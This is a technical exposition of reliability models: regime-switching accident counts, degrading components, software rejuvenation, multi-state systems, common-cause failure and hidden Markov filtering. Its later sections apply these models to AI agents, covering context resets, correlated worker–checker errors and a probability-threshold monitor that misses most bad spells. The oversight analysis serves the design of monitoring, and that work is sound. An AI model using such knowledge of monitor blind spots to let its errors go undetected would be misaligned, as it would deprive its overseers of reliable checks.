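A hidden environment is easier to check when someone else has recorded a likely cause, as in *Markov switching negative binomial models* (Malyshkina, Mannering and Tarko, 2008). The paper uses weekly counts of 5,769 accidents on 335 stretches of interstate highway in Indiana, covering 260 weeks from 1995 to 1999. In its model, all the stretches are in the same regime each week, one of two, and the regime can change from week to week. Within each regime the counts follow a negative binomial distribution, which allows for more variance than a Poisson distribution. The model used road characteristics and the season, but no weather data.

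| | Safer regime | Less safe regime |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents per stretch per week | 0.053 | 0.113 |
| Chance of leaving each week | 0.158 | 0.627 |
| Average spell | 6.3 weeks | 1.6 weeks |
| Long-run share of weeks | 80% | 20% |

Malyshkina and colleagues compared the fitted regimes with weather records. The weekly probability of the less safe regime had a correlation of 0.60 with snowfall and −0.52 with temperature, but over the whole year it had almost no correlation with total precipitation (0.03). When they added the weather variables to the model, the two regimes remained, and the new weekly probabilities had a correlation of about 0.9 with the old ones. So the regimes track winter weather but also reflect something that the weather variables don't account for.

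Allowing for regime switching also changed the estimated effect of winter. In the single-regime model, winter weeks have about 16% more accidents than autumn weeks, other things equal. Within the switching model's safer regime, winter weeks have about 15% fewer accidents than autumn weeks. The extra winter accidents are concentrated in a minority of bad weeks.

The switching model fits far better than the single-regime one. Its log marginal likelihood, which is the log of the data's probability averaged over the model's parameters, is higher by 299. Malyshkina and colleagues computed this with the harmonic mean formula, which can be unreliable and tends to favor complex models. They also report that the best log-likelihood rose by at least 336, but that figure treats the regime in each of the 260 weeks as known. Including the probability of a typical sequence of regimes, under the fitted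 transition probabilities, lowers the log-likelihood by about 125. The remaining gain of around 200 is still very strong evidence against the single-regime model.

It's weaker evidence that regimes persist. The single-regime model treats accidents on different roads in the same week as independent, so any model that lets whole weeks differ would improve on it. A fair test of persistence would use a model that draws each week's regime independently, but Malyshkina and colleagues don't report one. Their estimates imply a correlation of only $1 - 0.158 - 0.627 = 0.215$ between one week's regime and the next. A less safe week is followed by another 37% of the time, compared with 20% if weeks were independent, and the difference almost disappears after two weeks.

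Two regimes don't account for all the variation between weeks and roads either. The parameter for excess variance falls from 0.97 to 0.44 in the safer regime but rises to 1.16 in the less safe one. The less safe regime may be a mixture of several kinds of bad week. The choice of distribution within a regime matters less, since Poisson versions gave similar findings. *Markov switching models* (2008), a longer study of the same approach, reports the same for annual counts.

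The model could identify regimes that barely persist because its data covered 335 stretches of road at once. A week in the safer regime has about 18 accidents in total and a week in the less safe one about 38, so a single week's total is strong evidence of which regime applies. A single stretch of road has no accidents in most weeks, so its weekly count would provide very little evidence.

### What the models assume

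Mandjes and Spreij assume that failures don't affect the regime, as in the Gilbert–Elliott model. This is safe for power lines, whose failures don't change the weather, but less safe for roads, where an accident can cause a traffic jam that leads to another accident. Mandjes and Spreij also assume that the environment and the failure count never change at the same moment, which rules out a single event that causes a failure and changes the regime. For an AI agent, the first assumption may hold when the regime is a slow server or a difficult task. It fails if the agent's mistake stays in the files it goes on to edit and makes later steps harder.

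The failure rate must also be constant within a regime. Malyshkina and colleagues suggest that the less safe regime may reflect drivers who are slow to adjust to bad conditions. If so, the accident rate should fall during a spell as they adjust, but spells of 1.6 weeks are too short to show this in weekly counts. Where the regime is visible, an analyst can check whether the failure rate is constant by plotting it against the time since the regime began.

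Some changes in the rate have known causes. A rise in the number of insurance policies in force, for example, can bring more claims and look like a switch to a worse regime. Avanzi and colleagues avoid this by multiplying each regime's rate by a known measure of exposure, in this case the number of policies. For agents, the equivalent might be the number of tool calls per minute.

The Markov chain model also assumes that the time left in a regime doesn't depend on how long the regime has already lasted, so a storm that has gone on for ten hours is expected to last as much longer as one that has just begun. Zverkina (2020), in *About ergodicity and polynomial convergence rate of Generalized Markov modulated Poisson processes*, drops both this assumption and the one-way influence of the environment. Her model allows other distributions for the durations and lets every process affect the others'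 rates. She studies when such a system converges to a long-run distribution and how quickly. The state must then include how long ago each process last changed, and the short matrix formula for survival no longer applies.

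## Components that degrade before they fail

Bad weather raises a power line's failure rate for a few hours, but a worn bearing stays worn until someone replaces it. Reliability engineers model wear with a degraded state between working and failed.

"Degraded" can mean two things. A pump may deliver only 60% of its normal flow, which its users notice, or it may deliver full flow while a crack in its shaft makes it likely to fail within days.

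Qin, Niu and Li (2016), in *A combined method for reliability analysis of multi-state system of minor-repairable components*, model a component with several performance levels, such as the tons of oil a pipe can carry per minute. A minor failure takes it down one level and a minor repair takes it up one. Software can also degrade. Trivedi, Vaidyanathan and Goševa-Popstojanova, in *Modeling and Analysis of Software Aging and Rejuvenation*, describe a server that gets slower while its failure rate rises, and their model allows either change to happen without the other. If only the failure rate changes, users get no warning. The simplest model of this case has three states.

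### Healthy, degraded, failed

Suppose that a healthy component becomes degraded at rate $a = 0.01$ per hour, and that a degraded one fails at rate $b = 0.05$ per hour. It never recovers by itself and never fails while healthy. The probabilities of the three states then follow

$p_H' = -a\,p_H, \qquad p_D' = a\,p_H - b\,p_D, \qquad p_F' = b\,p_D.$

The component has survived if it is either healthy or degraded. Solving the equations from a healthy start and adding the two probabilities gives

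$R(t) = \dfrac{b\,e^{-at} - a\,e^{-bt}}{b-a} = 1.25\,e^{-0.01t} - 0.25\,e^{-0.05t}.$

The mean life is $100 + 20 = 120$ hours, and the chance of surviving 100 hours is 0.458. Only degraded components fail, so the failure rate among survivors is $b$ times the degraded share:

| Hours since the start | Share of survivors that are degraded | Failure rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 10 | 7.6% | 0.0038 |
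| 20 | 12.1% | 0.0061 |
| 50 | 17.8% | 0.0089 |
| 100 | 19.7% | 0.0099 |
| Long run | 20% | 0.01 |

The failure rate levels off at 0.01 rather than 0.05 because degraded components fail quickly and so never make up more than a fifth of the survivors.

### What a reset gains

Suppose someone returns the component to the healthy state every 10 hours, with no downside. The component then has a $R(10) = 0.979$ chance of surviving each interval and a $0.979^{10} = 0.81$ chance of surviving 100 hours, up from 0.46 without resets. Resets every 20 hours would give 0.70, and hourly resets 0.98. To fail, the component must degrade and break down within one interval, which for a short interval $\tau$ has a probability of about $ab\tau^2/2$. Halving the interval roughly quarters this probability but doubles the number of intervals, so the total risk roughly halves.

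A reset replaces the failure rate of an old component with that of a new one. If the failure rate is a constant $\lambda$, the two rates are equal, and the probability of surviving ten 10-hour intervals with resets between them is $(e^{-10\lambda})^{10} = e^{-100\lambda}$, the same as for 100 hours without a reset. If the failure rate falls with age, a reset can do harm by bringing back the high early rate.

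The effect of a reset depends on the state it leaves the process in. The two-regime process with error rates of 0.002 and 0.05 has a falling failure rate when it starts from its stationary distribution. Redrawing the regime from that distribution every 10 steps lowers the probability of surviving 100 steps from 0.575 to 0.54. If the process instead starts in the good regime and every reset returns it there, resets raise that probability from 0.595 to 0.70.

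Some resets don't affect the cause of the failures. Component B, for example, kept one mode throughout each 20-step job. Restarting B within a job without changing its mode leaves the chance of an error-free job at 0.902. Drawing a new mode after ten steps lowers that chance to 0.87, because most jobs still error-free at that point were in the good mode.

### Software rejuvenation

Programs that run for a long time can accumulate unreleased memory, locked files and rounding errors. Trivedi and colleagues mention the Patriot missile defence system, where such an accumulation led to a failure that killed people. They write that restarting the computer after every eight hours of running could have prevented it.

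In *Software rejuvenation*, Huang, Kintala and colleagues (1995) at AT&T Bell Labs proposed making such restarts routine. Rejuvenation means stopping a program in an orderly way and restarting it at once from a clean internal state. The group wrote a reusable module for this and described its use in a system that collected telephone billing data. They restarted long computations from a saved checkpoint so that the program didn't lose all its work.

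Their model is a Markov chain with four states, which Dohi, Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi, in *Analysis of Software Cost Models with Rejuvenation*, describe as follows:

- Robust: the program works and can't fail yet.
- Failure probable: it still works but may now fail.
- Failed: it is down until someone repairs it.
- Rejuvenating: it is down for a planned restart.

A program moves from robust to failure probable, and from there to either failed or rejuvenating. Repair and rejuvenation both return it to robust.

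A restart interrupts the service but is usually shorter and cheaper than a repair, so the question is how long to let the program run in the failure-probable state. Call this waiting time $\tau$, and let $F(\tau)$ be the chance that the program fails before the wait is over. A repair costs $K_f$ and takes $m_f$ hours on average, a restart costs $K_r$ and takes $m_r$, and the robust state lasts $m_0$. In this notation, Dohi and colleagues' long-run cost per hour is

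$C(\tau) = \dfrac{K_f F(\tau) + K_r\,(1-F(\tau))}{m_0 + m_f F(\tau) + m_r\,(1-F(\tau)) + \int_0^\tau (1-F(u))\,du}.$

The numerator is the expected cost of one cycle, from one robust state to the next, and the denominator is the cycle's expected length.

In Huang and colleagues' version, the failure rate is constant within the failure-probable state. Dohi and colleagues prove that the best policy is then either to restart as soon as the program enters that state or never to restart. A program that has been there for five hours is no more likely to fail in the next hour than one that has just entered, so waiting gives no information. The same result holds if the failure rate falls with time in the state. Waiting for a while before restarting can be best only if the rate rises.

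This theorem assumes that someone can see when the program enters the failure-probable state. In *Analysis of software rejuvenation using Markov regenerative stochastic petri net*, Garg, Telek and colleagues (1995) studied periodic restarts, which don't require knowing the program's state. The failure rate measured from the last restart rises over time even when the rate within each state is constant, so a best restart interval can exist after all.

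With the rates from the three-state example, a cost of 1 per restart and 10 per failure, and negligible downtime, the policies compare like this:

| Policy | Cost per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|
| Never restart | 83 |
| Restart every 10 hours | 119 |
| Restart every 40 hours (the best fixed interval) | 75 |
| Restart as soon as the program degrades | 10 |

The 10-hour resets, which worked well when they were free, now cost more than the failures they prevent. Even the best fixed interval saves only 10%, and at these rates a fixed schedule can save money only if a failure costs more than six times as much as a restart. If the degradation is visible, 1.2 times as much is enough. Most of the possible saving therefore depends on detecting the degraded state, directly or by inferring it from sensor data.

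### What field data showed

In *A Methodology for Detection and Estimation of Software Aging*, Garg, van Moorsel and colleagues (1998) tested whether software ages by recording the resources of UNIX workstations at Duke University every 15 minutes for about 53 days. On the three machines that had no outage, free memory fell and the use of swap space (disk space that stands in for memory) rose, and both trends were statistically significant. If free memory kept falling at the same rate, it would run out after 70, 162 and 337 days, so the study ended before any of the predicted dates.

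Four other machines had 12 outages between them. Memory or another resource was running out before eight of them, and the other four were linked to outages of a file server. But Garg and colleagues left out failures that showed no sign of exhaustion, so we can't tell from their data what share of all failures comes from ageing. They also say that the estimated exhaustion times don't fully explain when the machines failed.

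Trivedi and colleagues tried to improve the estimates by letting the rate of exhaustion depend on the workload. For one machine's swap space, the estimated time to exhaustion dropped from 2,276 days to 454. They consider the workload-based method better because machines had failed much earlier than the first method predicted. But a shorter estimate isn't necessarily more accurate. For free memory, the workload-based estimate was 50 days, but the confidence interval for the trend included zero, so the data are also consistent with no exhaustion.

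Machida (2013) found that the Mann-Kendall test, a standard test for a steady rise or fall, often reports ageing where there is none. Waiting for more data lowers the false-positive rate but delays detection. One difficulty is that memory use barely changes from one reading to the next, so thousands of readings contain far fewer independent observations.

Cotroneo and Cukic (2026) corrected for this in *Characterizing Software Aging in GPU-Based LLM Serving Systems*, which tested the software that runs language models on graphics processors. They ran six configurations for 36 hours each, all with the same model. Memory leaked in every configuration, at 1.8 to 157 kilobytes per hour in the main comparison. Even the fastest leak would total only about 110 megabytes in a month. Response times barely changed and error rates showed no upward trend, so users would have noticed almost nothing.

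None of the six runs crashed, and each configuration ran only once. The study is good evidence that resources leak, but it doesn't show a rising failure rate, which the case for rejuvenation requires. The UNIX data come closer because they include outages, but only 12.

### When the time already spent in a state matters

The dwell times of a Markov model are memoryless, like those of the storms in the weather model:

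$P(D > s+t \mid D > s) = P(D > t).$

In continuous time, only the exponential distribution has this property. That distribution is often wrong for wear, since a crack that has been growing for a month is usually closer to breaking the part than one that formed yesterday. Similarly, a program that leaks memory at a steady rate will run out of memory after a fairly predictable time.

A semi-Markov model allows any distribution of dwell times. The rate of leaving a state can then depend on how long the process has been there, although what happens after a change still depends only on the new state. The choice of distribution can matter a great deal for resets. Here the three-state example keeps its mean of 20 hours from degradation to failure, and only the distribution around that mean varies:

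| Time from degradation to failure | Survival to 100 hours, no resets | With a reset every 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Always exactly 20 hours | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Exponential | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| Half fail at once, the rest after an exponential time with a mean of 40 hours | 0.46 | 0.58 |

Without resets, the three versions are almost equally likely to survive 100 hours. With resets, the first version never fails, because no component stays degraded for more than 10 hours. In the last version, half of the failures come without a warning period, and resets can't prevent those. Someone who knows only the average times can't predict the effect of resets.

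Carnevali, Paolieri and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Software Rejuvenation Combining Time-Based and Inspection-Based Policies*, show how assuming exponential times affects a restart schedule. They modelled a network controller that takes 240 minutes on average to develop an error and another 840 to fail, with standard deviations of 180 and 600 minutes. Exponential distributions with the same means would have standard deviations of 240 and 840 minutes. The best restart interval was 600 minutes with exponential times and 420 with the better-fitting distributions. They chose the controller's times to be realistic and did not measure them on one controller. They also estimate the harm from using 600 minutes by mistake, but their figure is identical to the exponential model's own result at 600 minutes, so it may be a copying error.

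Each of their better-fitting distributions describes the sum of two exponential stages. Analysts often split a state into stages that the process passes through in order, which keeps the Markov equations while letting the chance of leaving the state depend on the time already spent there. The three-state model does the same for a component's whole life. An observer who can't distinguish healthy from degraded sees a single working state, whose dwell time is not memoryless.

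Trivedi and colleagues fitted a semi-Markov model to field data on the workload of one of the Duke machines. They used the longest stretch without a reboot or failure from more than three months of readings. They grouped the readings from that stretch into eight workload states and gave each state a dwell-time distribution built from two exponentials. They don't report how well a single exponential would have fitted.

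### An agent restarted with an empty context

An AI agent carries its instructions, earlier messages and tool call results from step to step in its context. During a long run, the context may accumulate mistakes and outdated results, which may make further errors more likely. Restarting the agent with an empty context would then resemble rejuvenation.

This is only an analogy. Cotroneo and Cukic measured ageing in the serving software, and *Investigating Software Aging in LLM-Generated Software Systems* (2025) found similar trends in four applications written by language models, but neither result is about an agent's context. Emptying the context also removes useful information, such as which approaches the agent has already tried, so the failure rate could be higher just after a restart. And a restart doesn't undo bad edits to files or make the task easier. Dohi and colleagues raise a similar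 problem for ordinary software, where a repair may not fully renew the system. They analyse a second model that adds a rejuvenation after every repair.

An experimenter could test the analogy by measuring how the failure rate per step varies with the number of steps since the last restart, at the same point in the same task. People tend to restart runs that are going badly, so comparing restarted runs with others in ordinary logs would be misleading. The experimenter could instead save the files and context of runs that have reached, say, step 50 without failing. Two copies of each run would then continue from the same files, one with its full context and the other with an empty one. A third copy could receive a short summary of progress, to separate the benefit of a clean context from the harm of losing information.

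If the context ages, the copies with an empty context should fail less often over the next steps, and their advantage should be larger at step 100 than at step 20. If the failure rate doesn't depend on the age of the context, the two kinds of copies should fail equally often, apart from any harm done by losing information. If the agent behaved like the three-state example, with steps in place of hours, and a restart made it healthy again, 8.7% of the continued copies would fail between steps 50 and 60, compared with 2.1% of the restarted ones. About 180 copies of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

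## Systems made of parts with several performance levels

Most systems have more than one part that can degrade. A pumping station may have two pumps, with one at full flow and the other at half. Whether that is enough depends on how much water people need. Reliability engineers call such a station a multi-state system, and they describe it with three things:

- The performance distribution of each part, which lists its possible outputs and their probabilities.
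- The structure function $\phi$, which gives the system's output for every combination of the parts' outputs.
- The demand $w$, the output that the system has to deliver.

If $G_1, \ldots, G_n$ are the outputs of the parts at some moment, the system's availability is the chance that it meets the demand at that moment:

$A(w) = P(\phi(G_1,\ldots,G_n) \ge w).$

*Structure Decision Making Based on Universal Generating Functions for Refrigeration System* (Frenkel, Khvatskin and Lisnianski, 2010) also calculates the expected output and the expected shortfall. The shortfall is the gap between demand and output, or zero if the system meets the demand.

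### From working or failed to many levels

Until the 1970s, nearly all reliability theory allowed only two states, working and failed, for both the parts and the system. Theorists called such a system coherent if improving a part never harms the system and every part makes a difference in at least one situation. There were a few early exceptions, including work on "cannibalization" (taking good parts from one place to use in another), which El-Neweihi and Proschan mention in *Multistate Reliability Models* (1978). The systems in the cannibalization work had several levels, but each part still either worked or failed.

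General theories followed in the late 1970s. El-Neweihi, Proschan and Sethuraman gave the parts and the system the same scale, from 0 (failed) to $M$ (perfect). They kept the first condition and strengthened the second, so that every level of every part has to matter. They also added a third condition, that the system is at level $j$ whenever all its parts are. A series system then performs at the level of its worst part, and a parallel system at the level of its best. For two parts, Barlow's narrower definition allows only those two systems, while the broader one allows more than 12 when there are three levels.

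The strengthened condition proved rather strict. El-Neweihi (1980), in an update also called *Multistate Reliability Models*, describes two weaker versions by Griffith. A system whose level is the average of its parts' levels, rounded down, satisfies the first weaker version but not the original. The original conditions are still used, for example in *Towards the Formal Performance Analysis of Multistate Coherent Systems* (2021), which formalises series and parallel systems for a computer theorem prover.

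The old design rule that a spare for each part is at least as good as a spare for the whole system also holds in these theories. For example, if two parts in series each work 90% of the time, two copies of the whole system give an availability of 96.4%, while duplicating each part gives 98.0%.

These definitions don't fit the pumping station. They imply that a system is never better than its best part, but two pumps at half flow can together deliver the full flow of one. Ross's definition covers this case because it allows any non-negative outputs and any increasing structure function.

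### Bookkeeping with polynomials

Suppose that each pump delivers 100 units with probability 0.80, 50 with probability 0.15 and nothing with probability 0.05. The pumps fail independently and feed the same main, so their outputs add up. There are nine combinations to go through. Ushakov's universal generating function, which he introduced in 1986, is a way of keeping track of them. It writes each pump as a polynomial, with outputs as exponents and probabilities as coefficients:

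$u(z) = 0.80\,z^{100} + 0.15\,z^{50} + 0.05\,z^{0}.$

The variable $z$ has no physical meaning. It's there because multiplying two powers of $z$ adds their exponents, as the main adds the flows, while the coefficients multiply, as the probabilities of independent events do. Squaring $u(z)$ and collecting equal powers gives the distribution for the station:

$U(z) = 0.64\,z^{200} + 0.24\,z^{150} + 0.1025\,z^{100} + 0.015\,z^{50} + 0.0025\,z^{0}.$

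The coefficient 0.1025 combines two ways of delivering 100 units: one pump at full flow with the other stopped (0.08), and both at half flow (0.0225). The availability is the sum of the coefficients of all terms whose exponent is at least the demand, which is 0.9825 for a demand of 100. The expected output is 175 units, and the expected shortfall at that demand is 1 unit.

A model with only two states has to count a pump at half flow as either failed or working:

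| Demand | Availability | Half flow counted as failed | Half flow counted as full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.9975 | 0.96 | 0.9975 |
| 100 | 0.9825 | 0.96 | 0.9975 |
| 150 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.9025 |
| 200 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.9025 |

At a demand of 100, the chance of falling short is 1.75%. Counting half flow as failure raises the estimate to 4%, and counting it as full flow lowers it to 0.25%.

Demand can vary too. *Continuous Multistate System Universal Generating Function* (Chacko, 2018) describes an index that weights the availability at each level of demand by the fraction of time spent at that level. If the station faces a demand of 100 70% of the time and 150 the rest of the time, the index is 0.952. This assumes that the pumps are no more likely to fail when demand is high.

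### Choosing the right rule

Ordinary polynomial multiplication works only when outputs add. In *Universal generating function & optimal redundancy problems*, Ushakov still multiplies the probabilities but combines the exponents by whatever rule fits the physics. For two pipes in series, the new exponent is the smaller of the two, because the narrower pipe limits the flow. Electrical resistances add in series, and their reciprocals add in parallel.

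The same pair of parts can need different rules for different tasks. Chacko gives the example of parallel processors that can't share a job. The job is done when the first processor finishes it, so the group is as fast as its fastest member. Under this rule, two pumps at half flow would together count as 50, and the availability at a demand of 100 would be 0.96, the same as if half flow were a failure. Two AI agents that attempt the same task separately are probably more like the processors than the pumps, since two half-finished solutions rarely add up to a finished one.

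A term can also include more than one quantity. Ushakov attaches a cost to each option and uses the method to choose how many spares to use. In his example, four units in series work with probabilities 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7 and cost 3, 5, 3 and 5 per copy. He combines the units one at a time, discarding any option that another beats on both cost and reliability. The cheapest design with a reliability of at least 0.97 has 6, 5, 5 and 4 copies of the units and costs 78.

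Frenkel and colleagues used the method to decide whether a supermarket should add a third fan to its refrigeration system, which had four compressors and two condenser fans. Each compressor failed about once a year and took a month to repair, while each fan failed about ten times a year and took a day. Cooling capacity was the smaller of what the compressors and the fans could support, and the shop needed a little less than half of the maximum. Their formulas give a long-run availability of 0.9976 with two fans and 0.9983 with three. A fourth fan would add almost nothing to availability, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the compressors.

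### The number of states

A full Markov model of a system needs a separate state for every combination of its parts' states. Ten pumps with three performance levels each require 59,049 states, and twenty require about 3.5 billion. Chacko lists three older approaches that are hard to apply to large systems. Extending the working/failed logic to many levels takes a lot of computing time, Markov models are practical only for small systems, and simulation is slow and expensive, especially for comparing many designs.

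Combining terms with the same total output after each polynomial multiplication avoids most of this work. Twenty identical pumps can deliver only 41 different totals, from 0 to 2,000 in steps of 50, so the polynomial never has more than 41 terms. The saving is smaller when the parts differ. In Chacko's example of two generators, one can produce 100, 60 or 0 megawatts and the other 100, 80, 40 or 0, and their 12 combinations give nine different totals.

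Collecting terms also discards information. The final polynomial gives the probability that the station delivers 100 units, but not which pump is at fault when it doesn't.

### Parts that change over time

The basic method uses one fixed set of probabilities for each part, usually the long-run ones. These are wrong for a station that has just opened with two new pumps, and an ageing part may never settle into a long-run distribution. Lisnianski (2012), in *Lz-Transform for a Discrete-State Continuous-Time Markov Process*, extended the method to such cases by letting the coefficients depend on time:

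$L_z\{G_j(t)\} = \sum_i p_{ji}(t)\,z^{g_{ji}}.$

Here $g_{ji}$ is the output of part $j$ in state $i$, and $p_{ji}(t)$ is the chance that the part is in that state at time $t$, given how it started. An analyst solves a small Markov model for each part, then combines the resulting polynomials at each moment in the usual way. The transition rates may change over time, but only continuously.

*Availability Assessment for Aging Refrigeration System by Using Lz-Transform* (Frenkel, Lisnianski and Khvatskin, 2012) applies the Lz-transform to a cooling system whose compressor has a rising failure rate. The compressor has five states, and each of two blocks of fans has three. A single Markov model of the system would have 45 states, but separate models of the compressor and the two blocks have only 11 equations in total. For a large supermarket, availability falls below the required 0.8 after 9.5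 years, so the ageing part of the compressor needs replacing then. A medium-sized shop needs less cooling, so the part can stay in use until the whole system is due for replacement at 15 years.

The transform gives the chance that the system meets the demand at time $t$, but doesn't directly give the chance that it has met the demand at every moment up to $t$, which is what reliability means when one failure is fatal. An availability of 0.9825 could mean one shortage of six days each year or 25 minutes of shortage every day. *Lz-transform and inverse Lz-transform application to dynamic reliability assessment for multi-state system* (Lisnianski and Ding, 2014) therefore uses an inverse transform, which recovers the underlying process, to find the reliability and the mean time to failure. Reliability is the relevant measure for an agent whose first uncaught error ruins the run.

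### When the parts share a regime

All these calculations multiply the probabilities of different parts, which is correct only if the parts are independent. El-Neweihi and Proschan assume independence in their survey, and Lisnianski does too in his method. In practice, parts are often not independent because they work under the same conditions.

Suppose the water is clean 90% of the time and dirty the rest. In clean water each pump delivers 100, 50 or 0 units with probabilities 0.85, 0.13 and 0.02. In dirty water the probabilities are 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32. Averaged over both, they are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 as before, so records of a single pump's output levels would show nothing new. The right calculation squares the polynomial for each kind of water and only then takes the average:

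$U(z) = 0.9\,(0.85z^{100}+0.13z^{50}+0.02)^2 + 0.1\,(0.35z^{100}+0.33z^{50}+0.32)^2.$

The availability at a demand of 100 is now 0.9636 rather than 0.9825. The station falls short about twice as often as predicted by the calculation that assumes independence, and nearly nine tenths of the shortages happen when the water is dirty.

This fix works if the pumps respond at once to changes in the water. If a pump that broke in dirty water stays broken after the water clears, the pumps' conditions depend on the water's past as well as its present state, so they are not independent even when the present state is known. The model must then track the water and all the pumps together, as the Markov model of power lines tracked the lines and the weather, and the number of states multiplies again.

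### A worker and its checker

The two-regime process from earlier can show how much this matters when one AI agent checks another's work. In this example, the worker follows that process, with error rates of 0.002 in its good regime and 0.05 in its bad one. The checker misses 10% of errors in its good regime and 50% in its bad one. Each agent spends 90% of its time in the good regime.

On average the worker makes an error on 0.0068 of its steps and the checker misses errors with probability 0.14. If their regimes are independent, the rate of undetected errors is the product of the two, $0.0068 \times 0.14 = 0.00095$ per step. If they are always in the same regime, it is

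$0.9 \times 0.002 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.05 \times 0.5 = 0.00268,$

or nearly three times as high. The bad regime accounts for 93% of these errors. In runs of 100 steps, with the switching probabilities of the earlier example, about 20% of runs would contain an undetected error, compared with 9% for independent regimes.

Partial sharing has a proportional effect. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two regimes, the rate is

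$0.00095 + 0.00173\,\rho.$

With $\rho = 0.5$, the checker is in its bad regime 55% of the time that the worker is in its bad regime, and the rate is 0.0018. For a real pair of agents, $\rho$ depends on what causes the regimes. A hard task could put both agents in the bad regime at once. A context full of outdated results would do so only if the checker reads the same context, so giving the checker a fresh context removes that shared cause but doesn't make a hard task easier for either agent.

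Tests of the checker can easily overlook the effect of shared regimes. If an experimenter plants errors at random steps, the checker misses 14% of them whether or not it shares the worker's regimes. But the worker makes most of its own errors in the bad regime, and a checker that shares that regime is at its worst then, so it misses 39% of the worker's errors. The experimenter has to measure the miss rate on the worker's own errors, which requires a separate audit to find the ones the checker missed. In 10,000 audited steps, the checker would miss about 27 errors with shared regimes and 10 with independent ones.

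Adding more checkers of the same kind helps much less when they all share the regime:

| Number of checkers | Undetected errors per step, independent regimes | Undetected errors per step, shared regime | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00095 | 0.00268 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 0.00013 | 0.00127 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 0.00002 | 0.00063 | 34 |

Each extra checker removes 86% of the remaining errors if the checkers' regimes are independent, but only about half if they share a regime, because each checker misses half of the errors in the bad regime. Halving the time spent in the bad regime would cut the rate from 0.00268 to 0.00144, almost as much as adding a second checker would. Even the shared-regime figures are optimistic if some errors are harder for every checker to spot, because the calculation assumes that checkers' misses are independent within a regime.

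### Common-cause failure

Risk analysts for nuclear and chemical plants call this problem common-cause failure, in which several parts that are supposed to back each other up fail for the same reason. The beta-factor model, which is simple and widely used, assumes that in a fixed fraction $\beta$ of each part's failures, all the other parts of the same kind fail too, and that the remaining failures are independent.

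The beta-factor model describes events like the collapsing tower that takes out two power lines, whereas a shared regime acts like the weather. The two mechanisms gave similar results for pairs of lines, but their results can differ for larger groups. In the pumping station, each pump is completely stopped 5% of the time, and both are stopped 1.06% of the time, compared with 0.25% if they were independent. A beta-factor model with $\beta$ at about 0.18 gives the same 1.06%, but it predicts that three pumps would all be stopped 0.90% of the time, which makes a third pump look hardly worth buying. The shared regime gives 0.33%, so a third pump would eliminate about two thirds of the time when every pump is stopped.

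## Inferring hidden regimes from recorded outcomes

Every calculation so far started from known error rates and switching probabilities. For a real process, an analyst has to estimate them from a record of outcomes that doesn't include the regimes. The standard tool is the hidden Markov model (HMM), which became popular in speech recognition. *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models* (Pohle, Langrock and colleagues, 2017) describes how ecologists now use HMMs to infer from an animal's movements whether it is resting, foraging or travelling.

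### The model and its likelihood

In an HMM, the hidden regime $S_t$ follows a Markov chain with starting probabilities $\delta$ and transition matrix $P$. The outcome $y_t$ depends only on the current regime, through the emission probabilities $b_i(y) = P(Y_t = y \mid S_t = i)$. The running example is an HMM with two possible outcomes (error or clean step) and error rates of 0.002 and 0.05.

The likelihood is the probability of the whole record for a given set of parameters. Let $B(y)$ be the diagonal matrix of the emission probabilities of outcome $y$, which is $E$ for an error and $D$ for a clean step. Then

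$L = \delta\,B(y_1)\,P\,B(y_2)\,P \cdots P\,B(y_T)\,\mathbf{1}.$

The joint likelihood of several independent runs is the product of their individual likelihoods. With two regimes, a 100-step run has $2^{100}$ possible regime paths, about $10^{30}$, and the matrix product sums their contributions to the likelihood in a few hundred multiplications.

### The forward recursion

The forward recursion evaluates this product from left to right. Suppose the record is an error followed by two clean steps, and the process starts from its stationary distribution, with a 10% chance of being in the bad regime.

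1. Weigh the regimes by the first outcome. Multiply each regime's starting probability by its error rate and divide by the sum, 0.0068. As before, the probability of the bad regime after an error is 0.735, or about 0.74.
2. Predict the next regime with the transition matrix, which gives the same 0.672 as before.
3. Weigh the prediction by the next outcome. For a clean step, the weights are $0.672 \times 0.95 = 0.638$ and $0.328 \times 0.998 = 0.328$. The probability of the bad regime is $0.638/0.966 = 0.66$.
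4. Repeat the last two operations for each further step. The second clean step brings the probability down to 0.59.

The divisors (0.0068, 0.966 and 0.969) are the probabilities of each outcome given the earlier ones. Their product, 0.0064, is the likelihood. For a long record this product becomes too small for a computer to store, so programs divide at every step, as here, and add up the logs of the divisors. Avanzi and colleagues needed this kind of scaling for an insurance data set with more than half a million points.

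### A live estimate for a monitor

Each of these probabilities uses only the outcomes so far, so a monitor could compute it while the process is running. Engineers call this filtering. If the clean steps continue, the probability of the bad regime falls below 0.5 after the fourth clean step, to 0.25 after the tenth and to 0.11 after the twentieth. A second error straight after the first would instead raise it to 0.98.

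A monitor that pauses the process whenever the probability exceeds 0.9 would therefore let the first error pass, but would pause after a second error within nine steps of it. It would miss most bad spells, because when they have an error rate of 0.05 and last 11 steps on average, 63% contain no error and only 12% contain two or more.

Signals other than errors can also help identify the regime. Suppose that a step takes unusually long with probability 0.1 in the good regime and 0.5 in the bad one. HMMs usually assume that different measurements are independent given the regime, so their emission probabilities multiply. From a stationary start, three slow steps in a row with no errors would raise the probability of the bad regime to 0.89. If slow steps and errors share a cause other than the regime, multiplying their probabilities counts the same evidence twice.

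### Looking back, and fitting the model

The forward recursion needs the parameters, and it estimates only the present regime. Other algorithms estimate past regimes or the parameters themselves:

| Method | What it takes in | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Forward recursion | Parameters and the record so far | The probability of each regime now, and the likelihood |
| Forward–backward | Parameters and the whole record | The probability of each regime at every step |
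| Viterbi | Parameters and the whole record | The single most likely regime path |
| Expectation–maximisation (Baum–Welch) | The record, the number of regimes and a starting guess | One set of estimated parameters |
| Bayesian sampling | The record, the number of regimes and a prior distribution | Many sets of parameters, drawn according to their posterior probability |

The forward–backward algorithm adds a second pass from the end of the record, which computes the probability of all later outcomes given each possible regime at step $t$. Multiplying this by the forward result and rescaling gives the probability of each regime given the whole record. In the example, the two clean steps after the error lower the probability that the process was in the bad regime at the error from 0.735 to 0.719.

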